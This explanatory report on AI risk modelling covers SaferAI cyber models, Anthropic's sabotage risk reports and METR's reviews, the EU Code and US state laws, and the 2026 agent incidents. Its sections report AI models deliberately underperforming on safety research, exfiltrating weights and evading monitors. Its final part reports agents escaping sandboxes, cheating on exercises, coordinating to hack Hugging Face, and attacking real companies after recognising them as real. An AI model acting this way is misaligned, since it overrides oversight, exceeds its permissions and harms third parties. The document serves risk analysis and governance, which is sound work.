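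A lower bound can show that a risk is above a limit but not that it is below one. Suppose a regulator will accept at most $1 billion a year of extra damage from AI-assisted cyber attacks. If the nine models' estimates add up to $1.2 billion, and they are sound and don't overlap, the damage is over the limit whatever the models omit. If they add up to $600 million, the damage is at least that much but could still be over the limit. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider lower bounds more useful for comparing safeguards than for setting limits or showing that a system is safe, tasks that may require cautious upper estimates.

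As in the cooled vessel example, missing causes can also change which safeguard looks better, but only if they favour the other safeguard by more than the modelled difference. If staff training would prevent $100 million of damage in the modelled scenarios and faster software repairs would prevent $60 million, training remains the better choice unless repairs would prevent over $40 million more than training in the omitted scenarios.

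The estimate may also not be a true lower bound, because cautious inputs can offset missing causes, as they did for the vessel. The SaferAI models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's abilities and that defenders do not improve their defences in response, both of which raise the estimate. If an AI company's safeguards prevented 40 per cent of the $600 million, and omitted scenarios added $200 million, the true total would be $560 million, which is below the supposed lower bound.

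Murray and colleagues suggest a way to apply a limit when modelling only a few scenarios. The modeller works out how each scenario relates to the wider category it represents and scales the category's limit down to match. If ransomware against small firms causes a fifth of the damage in its category, a limit of $1 billion for the category becomes $200 million for that scenario. AI may change the proportions, however, which would make the scaled limit unreliable. Suppose AI raises the damage in the scenario from $100 million to $150 million, but triples it in the rest of the category, from $400 million to $1.2 billion. The scenario is still within its limit, but the category's total is $1.35 billion, which is $350 million over.

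The workshop participants expected that the field would need several models with different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between such models should increase confidence in the result, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. But as with the two methods that DHS compared, models can also agree because they share a mistake, such as starting from the same incomplete list of attacks.

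### Bayesian networks

The workshop paper compares SaferAI's method with one that Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and others proposed earlier in 2026. Their method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but uses them to follow one kind of attack through its steps. Jackson et al.'s network represents the wider system, including defences, and estimates the chance that an AI-assisted threat crosses a limit set by regulators.

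The main advantage of a network is that it can handle causes that affect several steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an AI system is equally likely to be good or bad at this kind of work. Each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the system is good and 20 per cent if the system is bad, which averages 50 per cent. Treating the steps as independent gives a 25 per cent chance that both succeed. A network with the system's ability as a shared cause gives ½ × 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.2, or 34 per cent. A network could also include an outage that weakens several defences as a shared cause.

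Jackson and colleagues note several limits. The tables grow quickly. A variable with eight yes-or-no causes needs 256 rows, and experts have little data for filling them in. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders adapting to each other, which is the central problem in the bioterrorism dispute. The modeller also has to decide which variables to include, so an outage affects the result only if someone thought to include it.

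### Guarantees for the worst events

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, argues against relying on probabilities alone. It examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine two kinds of evidence. Engineers provide deterministic guarantees for events that society considers unacceptable, and use probabilities for the wider range of risks. A deterministic guarantee is evidence that a system will meet a set safety requirement under stated conditions, however likely those conditions are.

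A guarantee can reduce the need for a complete list of causes. The owner of the cooled vessel could replace it with one whose walls can hold the highest pressure the reaction could produce. The new vessel would survive overheating caused by a broken pump, a mains outage, a saboteur who cuts the power, or anything else that nobody had listed. The guarantee would still fail if the engineer underestimates the maximum pressure or someone weakens the walls.

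Touzet and colleagues think strong guarantees of this kind are hard to give for today's AI. Engineers design an aircraft part by part, but developers produce an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data, so they have no blueprint they could use to prove how it will behave. The group calls for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. A company can sometimes give a narrower guarantee without understanding the model, for example by keeping it physically disconnected from dangerous equipment, but this doesn't protect against a criminal who runs a similar model on his own computer.

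For the remaining risks, Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which regulators require developers to model scenarios, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The European Union already expects developers of the most advanced models to do some risk modelling, under a code described in a later case. If the limits apply to total risk, auditors would have to judge the choice of scenarios as well as the calculations, and the workshop found no agreed standard for doing that.

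## Company risk reports on sabotage by AI models

SaferAI's cyber models cover people who use AI against someone else. AI companies have begun to assess a different danger, that a model will sabotage the work of the people who run it. Anthropic (2025) released a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4 in October. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a six-month project that required information from hundreds of people.

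Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It gave no probability because it thought nobody yet understood the routes to harm well enough for its staff to agree on a precise figure. Readers therefore can't add this risk to others the way they could add the yearly frequencies for the cooled vessel.

### Harm that starts with the model

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) defines sabotage risk as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", so the initiating event is something the model does on its own. The report excludes threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role. It explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, had so far dealt mainly with dangerous misuse by people.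 Anthropic produced the report as practice for a future duty to assess dangers that begin with the model.

It covers nine pathways:

- deliberately poor work on safety research, spread over many tasks
- a few well-chosen acts of sabotage against that research
- hidden weaknesses in the company's code that later models could use
- corrupted training data for later models
- leaks of the company's secrets
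- copying a model's weights to an outside server and running it there
- running an unauthorised copy inside the company
- sabotage of research at other AI developers
- slanting the information that reaches government decision-makers

Each of these would make a later catastrophe more likely without being one itself, so the harm from sabotage depends on how large the other risks already are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company's first full report under version 3 of the policy, gave priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half or more.

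Suppose such sabotage has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would raise the risk of catastrophe by half, from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. It then adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall risk. If the modeller has left out other causes and the risk without sabotage is really 6 per cent, the same sabotage would raise it to 9 per cent and add 0.03 points. Leaving out other causes therefore makes the sabotage estimate too low as well, even if it covers every sabotage pathway.

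### Why a short list might be enough

Anthropic calls the pathways on its list "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each of them would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophe overall. It doesn't claim that the list is complete. In the February report, Anthropic lists eight pathways and argues that these, together with others that share their risk factors and can be mitigated by the same safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk.

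This argument is mainly about barriers. If the barriers that block the listed pathways also block the unlisted ones, the gaps in the list matter little. The most general barrier is the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals, which Anthropic counts as moderate or strong protection on every pathway.

If a risk estimate multiplies the chance that a model has dangerous goals by the chance that at least one pathway would then succeed, missing a cause of dangerous goals matters far more than missing a pathway. Suppose the chance of dangerous goals is 1 per cent, and each of eight pathways would then have an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 57 per cent, so the overall risk is 0.57 per cent. An unlisted ninth pathway would raise it only to 0.61 per cent. But if the company has overlooked a separate cause of dangerous goals, also with a 1 per cent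 chance, the overall risk nearly doubles to 1.13 per cent.

The argument is weakest for harm that takes only one simple step. A model with a long or difficult plan must repeatedly avoid mistakes and detection, and Anthropic expects that it would withdraw the model or watch it more closely after even a few clearly detected attempts. Leaking secrets takes few actions and little skill. In the pilot, Anthropic considered leaks the least well-mitigated pathway and the one most likely to cause a significant incident, although it expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

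The February list no longer includes leaks. Leaving them out may make little difference to the risk of catastrophe, but the general argument would be equally weak for any other unlisted pathway that needs only one simple act.

Both reports also list changes that would put their conclusions in doubt. In February these included a government coming to rely heavily on an AI model for high-stakes decisions, and a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the last. Readers can use such a list to tell when an assumption no longer holds, but only if someone wrote that assumption down.

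### METR's reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether the list of nine pathways was adequate. METR agreed that low risk on all nine would indicate low sabotage risk overall, and that the risk was low. In the two pathways on safety research, Anthropic had concentrated on how well the model carries out its tasks. METR thought it should also have considered how a model could steer researchers towards less useful projects, but classed this as a minor issue.

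METR's more serious objections concerned the general barriers. It thought a model might pursue misaligned goals without mentioning them in its written reasoning. It also thought Anthropic overstated how far it could rule out a model recognising its tests and distorting the results. METR still considered significant sabotage unlikely, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities. But these objections apply to every pathway, including the unlisted ones, for which the general barriers are Anthropic's only protection.

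The review also led Anthropic to correct some of its evidence. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the pilot. METR wanted to compare the company's answers with those of its employees, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. An outside reviewer with this much access can test the company's claims more easily than discover a danger the company never mentioned.

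In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a separate document nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February report. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research. Reviewing sections separately lets reviewers go into detail, but a cause that spans two sections may get no proper review.

### Four categories and what falls outside them

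The February report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it runs only internally. It brings some human threats into the same document as sabotage, with a separate rating for each of four categories:

| Category | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that greatly speeds up technical progress | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
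| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic chose threats that are highly likely, could do great damage, and are clearly made more dangerous by AI. It gave lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it had a specific reason to expect AI to change that. SaferAI's preference for scenarios with historical precedents has a similar effect, but Anthropic's exception leaves more room for new kinds of attack.

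Anthropic says it would rather study a few risks closely than spread its effort over many. Other teams at the company work on some of the remaining risks, and separate documents cover additional legal requirements. The next table shows where the February report puts the causes that a fuller list would include.

| Initiating event | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A model pursues dangerous goals or makes an innocent mistake in high-stakes work | The sabotage section, with eight pathways |
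| A person corrupts a model during training | The sabotage section, as a limit on its evidence |
| A thief steals a model's weights | The protections against weapons misuse, and an appendix on security |
| Customers seek chemical or biological weapons | Two sections, each with its own rating |
| Customers use a model for cyber attacks | Other company research, outside the four categories |
| An outage, a war or a supplier's error | Not one of the four categories |

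The sections do refer to one another in places. For example, Anthropic notes that if a model copied itself to an outside server, misuse would become more likely, because criminals might steal the weights from there.

### People who corrupt a model

In one of the eight pathways, an AI model corrupts training data to influence its successors. An employee or an outsider could also corrupt the data, by planting examples that give a model a backdoor or a hidden loyalty. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. A model with a hidden loyalty serves one person or group while appearing to serve everyone.

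Anthropic discusses human tampering in the sabotage section. It says it can't definitively rule out sabotage of training, and that a narrowly targeted backdoor would be especially hard for its tests to catch. It also thinks its safeguards could be somewhat less effective against a model that a competent adversary has corrupted. It knows of no successful attack of this kind on governments that use its models and considers success unlikely, though it is less confident because it has a limited view of government use.

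These warnings are candid, but human tampering has no pathway or rating of its own, so readers can't tell how far the "very low" rating accounts for it. Accounting for this kind of omission nearly doubled the risk in the example with eight pathways, because a saboteur supplies the dangerous goals that ordinary training probably would not.

Anthropic's evidence about its models' goals is also weaker if a saboteur has secretly changed a model's training. It relies partly on the good record of earlier models with similar training, which is useful for assessing dangers from the normal training process but much less useful when someone has tampered with it.

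### A person and a model together

Separate assessments can also miss harm that needs both a person and a model. For example, an employee who wants to ruin the company's safety research but lacks the skill might persuade a capable model to help with something it wouldn't do unprompted. The model would be following a person's instructions, so the case doesn't fit a definition based on autonomous action. The misuse sections don't cover it either, because they are about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's tests do measure how readily a model cooperates with harmful requests, but all eight pathways start from the model's own misaligned action.

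Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an employee attempts this. She succeeds one time in 50 working alone and one time in five with the model's help. The model also has a one in 5,000 chance each year of doing the same damage by itself. An insider assessment that ignores AI and a sabotage assessment that ignores people would each put the annual chance of damage at one in 5,000, for a total of one in 2,500. If the employee can always get the model's help, the true chance is about one in 450.

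Another gap appears when two assessments rely on the same safeguard. Anthropic's security monitoring is mainly designed to catch outside hackers and malicious employees, but the company also relies on it for some protection against misaligned models. Suppose a company expects one sabotage attempt by a model and one attempt to steal model weights every ten years, and its monitoring stops 99 per cent of both. Successful sabotage and successful theft would then each happen 0.001 times a year on average.

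If an insider disables the monitoring for one year in 50, and half of all attempts succeed during that time, each rate roughly doubles, to 0.002. Protecting the monitoring from insiders would prevent about 0.001 successful acts a year in each of the sabotage and theft assessments. A manager who read only one assessment would see half the benefit and might decide that the protection cost too much.

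Anthropic's safeguards also include earlier Claude models, which it uses to run some of its tests and to watch for misaligned actions. If someone had corrupted several generations of models in the same way, the fault could affect both the model under test and the models checking it.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, treats misaligned models as a new kind of insider risk because, like human insiders, they may pursue goals their organisation did not intend. A single insider assessment covering both people and models would make shared safeguards easier to see. It would still need to include people and models acting together, which a list with separate entries for "employee" and "model" could miss.

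### Filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. A blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The report also revealed that safeguards against misuse had failed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had been missing from those chats for eleven months before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

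A missing filter shows that a safeguard can be absent for a long time without a saboteur. It doesn't show that any contractor tried to build a weapon. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its main protections against such weapons. More research into how well the filters work would not have corrected the rating for conversations that never passed through them.

The disclosure is also a reason to take the reports seriously, since it made the company's own earlier verdict look worse. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Readers must make a similar assumption about any company that chooses which facts to publish about itself.

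### Safety cases need an argument about what is missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, have long been used in industries where failures can kill people. Bowman and colleagues called the pilot a "risk report" to make clear that they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a preset limit.

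An omission matters more in a safety case than in a risk report. Suppose a company may deploy a model only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent, and the causes it has studied add up to 0.4 per cent. A risk report can cover only those causes if it states its scope, but a safety case must also give a good reason to believe that all other causes together add less than 0.6 per cent. The company doesn't have to name all the other causes, but it needs evidence that they are rare or that its barriers would stop them.

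In practice, Anthropic's reports need much of the same argument. A verdict of "very low" implies an upper limit on the risk, even without a number, so a large omitted cause would make it wrong. Anthropic tries to supply the missing step by claiming that the pathways are representative. This claim is reasonably persuasive for a model that develops bad goals through ordinary training, but much less so for one that someone has deliberately corrupted.

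The risks a safety case covers also depend on when it begins. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. A safety case for release can start with the finished model. One for a training run would have to start earlier and account for people tampering with the data, harmful actions by a model that is still learning, and the absence of safeguards that engineers don't switch on until release. Otherwise, a company could show that a model is safe to release even though harm had already occurred during training.

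## The EU Code of Practice and US state laws: lists of risks set by law

Anthropic itself chose the four categories in its February report. Lawmakers and officials in the European Union and three American states now choose some of the categories for the largest AI companies.

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives companies a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter a minimum standard of practice that may indicate what other countries will come to expect.

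### Four fixed risks and a search for others

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the official text, sets out how a company must identify risks. The company starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists the risks of these types that its model could create, drawing on past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, which supervises these companies for the Commission. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Whatever this search finds, the company must add four risks:

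- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents of these kinds easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

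The search for other risks is broad, and the Code's examples include major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure and concentration of power. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A power cut that stops a hospital's AI system would probably fail this test, because it would do much the same harm if the system were simple. This limit is sensible for rules about advanced models, but it can exclude external causes before anyone models them.

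For each remaining risk, the company writes scenarios, models how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate". The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios, so the company has to judge how many a risk such as cyber offence needs.

Finally, the company decides whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. It must include a safety margin that allows for errors in similar past assessments and for the possibility that people might bypass or switch off safeguards. The margin could partly substitute for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but the Code doesn't specify its size.

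A company can skip outside testing for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the company must foresee no materially different scenario for the new model. This comparison can't reveal a cause that the company overlooked for both models.

### What "state of the art" requires

Measure 3.3 of the Code requires companies to use risk modelling methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and best practice as the methods AI companies accept as best at the time. Neither definition includes a modelling method or a test for choosing one, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is.

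A company could therefore defend modelling a few scenarios with a number for every step, as in SaferAI's cyber models, or surveying many risks and giving each a rough level. It must keep a written justification for its choice and show it to the AI Office on request. Officials can question the justification, but without an agreed standard they would struggle to prove that a method falls short.

Leaving the term open is reasonable because methods are changing quickly. A rule that named one method in 2025 might have forced companies to keep using it after researchers had found a better one. The drawback is that two companies can follow the same measure and disagree about whether sabotage belongs in the model.

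### Stolen weights and insiders

The Code treats theft of model weights as both a source of risk and a security problem. An appendix lists vulnerability to theft, weak infrastructure security and the ease of removing a model's guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk. Companies consider these sources when they search for further risks, and they must account for what they learn in their modelling. Theft can therefore enter the risk model, but no measure requires companies to include a scenario that starts with theft.

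The security rules are much more specific. A company must name the attackers it will defend against, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This description serves the same purpose as the design-basis threat for a nuclear plant.

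Suppose a company can stop such a group, but a foreign state still has a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights, and a theft has a 4 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe. Theft then adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the company estimates the yearly risk from its own customers at 0.1 per cent and leaves theft out because the security team handles it, it will report only a third of the combined risk.

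The Code's definition of insider threats includes disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy their own weights to another server. Companies must check the backgrounds of people who could reach unreleased weights, train staff to report threats, isolate models and look for tampering in training data, though they may instead take other steps that achieve the same aims. A company can meet these security requirements without estimating how likely sabotage is.

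None of these security duties apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. But the exemption also removes the duty to check training data for tampering, and an employee could still plant a backdoor in a weaker model and harm every customer who relies on it.

### Three state laws with nearly the same list

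California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

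- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

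The bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same three causes and thresholds for harm. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026).

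Lawyers differ slightly on how closely the final texts match. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the New York and California definitions are the same, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's "virtually identical" to both. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that the last cause in New York's definition, a model evading control, counts only if the model does so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This condition would rarely matter after an escape that killed more than 50 people, but it could matter when a company decides which escapes to assess in advance.

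Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that all three laws exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form and from lawful federal government activity, as well as harm that a model caused together with other software without materially contributing to it. A lawful military operation in which an AI system killed thousands of people would therefore not count.

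The single-incident rule can exclude more expected damage than it includes. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing $1.5 billion in one incident, and a 25 per cent chance each year of stealing $2 million from each of 1,000 firms in separate incidents. The expected annual loss is $15 million from the large theft and $500 million from the small ones. An assessment limited to the legal definition would count only the large theft, which is about 3 per cent of the total expected loss.

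All three state lists describe what an AI model does, which may come late in the chain of events. In a fault tree, "evades control" would sit above the events that made it possible, such as a training error, an employee removing the model's limits or an outage that stopped the monitoring. A company could treat these as part of the listed cause, but the laws only require it to publish a framework describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities and reduces the risk. It doesn't have to write scenarios, estimate probabilities or trace an escape back to its initiating event.

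### Four cases

Suppose that each of the following kills 60 people:

- **An attack by a user:** A criminal directs a model through every step of a cyber attack that shuts down several hospitals.
- **Sabotage by an employee:** Someone at the developer secretly retrains a medical model to give wrong advice, and doctors follow it.
- **An accident caused by a supplier:** A cloud company's faulty update mixes up the patient records that a model uses, and doctors give patients the wrong drugs.
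- **An AI acting on its own:** An agent escapes its developer's control and disables a power grid to avoid being shut down.

The table shows whether a company has to consider each case when it assesses risk. The answers are interpretations of the texts, which a court or regulator might read differently.

| Case | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
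| Attack by a user | Yes, as cyber offence | Probably not, because a person directs the attack | As California | As California |
| Sabotage by an employee | Security duty; in the risk model only if the company includes it | Security duty; not a listed cause | As California | As California |
| Accident caused by a supplier | Only if the company's search finds it and it counts as systemic | No | As California | As California |
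| AI acting on its own | Yes, as loss of control | Yes | Yes, perhaps with the extra condition | Yes |

The state laws don't count the deaths from the user's attack, even though California's legislators named AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that concerned them. This result depends on the words "no meaningful human oversight". The same deaths would count if the criminal had started an agent and left it to attack the hospitals on its own. They would also count if he had used the model's expert help to make a chemical weapon.

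In the sabotage case, all three laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. Developers must also report unauthorised modification of the weights as an incident once someone is hurt. The wrong medical advice is still hard to fit under any listed cause, because doctors were overseeing the model and it hadn't escaped anyone's control.

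The supplier's accident does not qualify either, for a similar reason. Even if the model materially contributed to the deaths, it did so by making a mistake based on bad data, and a person who did the same would probably not be guilty of murder or assault.

### Is a fixed list a good idea?

A fixed list makes companies easier to compare. Suppose company A puts the EU's four risks at 0.4 per cent in total. Company B puts them at 0.3 per cent but also finds two other risks of 0.1 per cent each, so its total is 0.5 per cent and it looks more dangerous because it searched harder. If both companies report the four fixed risks separately, a regulator can see that B's figure for those risks is lower. Large developers in Illinois must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which may make such comparisons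 easier still.

A list is also easier to enforce, because an official can check whether a company assessed cyber offence without having to prove that the company should have considered that risk. Without a list, companies may overlook many risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

The argument against a fixed list is that companies will model what the law names and neglect the rest. Ziosi and colleagues point out that decisions about scope influence which harms get attention and which tools analysts use. A safety team with a limited budget will assess the listed causes first and may never assess an unlisted one, such as a supplier's faulty update.

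Lists also go out of date. California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois require their agencies to recommend any changes to the law in yearly reports, which start in 2028 and 2029. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

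The EU's combination of four fixed risks and an open search is the better design, because companies can be compared on the same four risks but also have to look for others. Its weakness is that a company can search half-heartedly, and an official who suspects this has to argue about a risk the Code does not name.

### Enforcement

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allowed the Commission to start fining providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Among the state laws, only California's applied during 2026. New York and Illinois can't penalise anyone under theirs until the laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also gives large developers until 2028 to publish a framework and begin yearly independent audits. The auditors will check whether a company followed the Illinois law's rules on frameworks, so they need not object if the company ignored a cause that the law doesn't list.

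In California, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The New York bill sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, large developers face penalties for failing to publish required documents, making false statements about risk, failing to report incidents or breaking their own frameworks. The penalty for breaking a framework could discourage companies from voluntarily adding causes to it. For example, a developer that promises to assess supplier failures can be penalized for not doing so, a risk it could avoid by leaving them out.

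Incident reports could help regulators find causes that the lists omit, but the state laws require little detail. A California developer has 15 days to report the date of an incident, the reason it qualifies and a short description. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and require much the same information. The EU Code requires reports to include the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary of them is due by 1 January 2027.

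The rules differ most over stolen weights. Under the EU Code, a company must report a serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. Under the state laws, a developer must report a theft as an incident only once it has led to death or injury. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) does require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, as do the other two states' laws. But a thief could hold a working copy of a model for months without the developer having to tell any of the three states.

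## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the models

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations several times, mostly while companies were testing how well the agents could hack. These incidents can show whether the modellers' lists of causes included the kinds of events that started them, but not whether any estimate of catastrophic risk is accurate, because no catastrophe followed.

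### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking exercises with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the models without some of the safeguards its products have, to measure their full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet, and could fetch software only through an internal service.

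Some of the exercises were impossible to complete as intended. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the software service to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login details they had found exposed online to gain administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure. They also copied four private code repositories.

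*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to help each other cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this collaboration, and about 700 agents joined it.

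Because of the message board, the sandboxes were not independent barriers. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, about one gets out on average. If they can, and any agent that finds a way out tells the rest, there is a 70 per cent chance that they all get out, so the average is about 840. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that personal AI agents linked by email or shared documents would have all the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers.

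Monitoring and human judgement failed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs of trouble. In May, agents that couldn't finish their tasks began leaving notes for each other, and some reached the internet. An internal team saw part of this. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking exercise but decided that the exercise did not have to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over the software service, and the company took it offline. The exercises resumed on 7 July with new restrictions, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

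A few safeguards worked. Hugging Face's systems denied some of the agents' requests for wider access, and OpenAI found no sign that any of its systems had run a corrupted file that an agent planted. But OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

### Exercises left open to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers, supplied the exercises used in the runs. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

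In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Each time, the model recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it before the package registry's security removed it about an hour later. The model had reasoned early on that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a company's application, realised that the target was real, and stopped.

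The research model's judgement was therefore a barrier that worked, though late. In the second case, the registry's security limited the damage. Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice the intrusions. The earliest run dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected them either.

Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) describes a test at Irregular in which one of its models, also told that it had no internet access, attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model compromised an outside organisation during an Irregular test. According to a report that Willison quotes, Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in an Irregular test.

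Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, adds that agents in training or evaluation accessed the statistics reporting service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Customer misuse is unlikely in that setting, but the setting doesn't show whether the agents got past a working barrier or found an open connection.

### One contractor, several developers

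Irregular's mistake was a common cause within each exercise because it disabled two barriers at once. It left the connection open, and it made the instructions false, so a model that would have refused to attack a real company had reason to think the company was fictional.

The contractor was also a common cause across the industry, since four competing developers had break-ins during its tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the disclosures that followed Anthropic's involve the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that a shared root cause does not make several incidents into one. The OECD monitor that published *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) files the OpenAI, Anthropic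 and Meta cases under a single entry.

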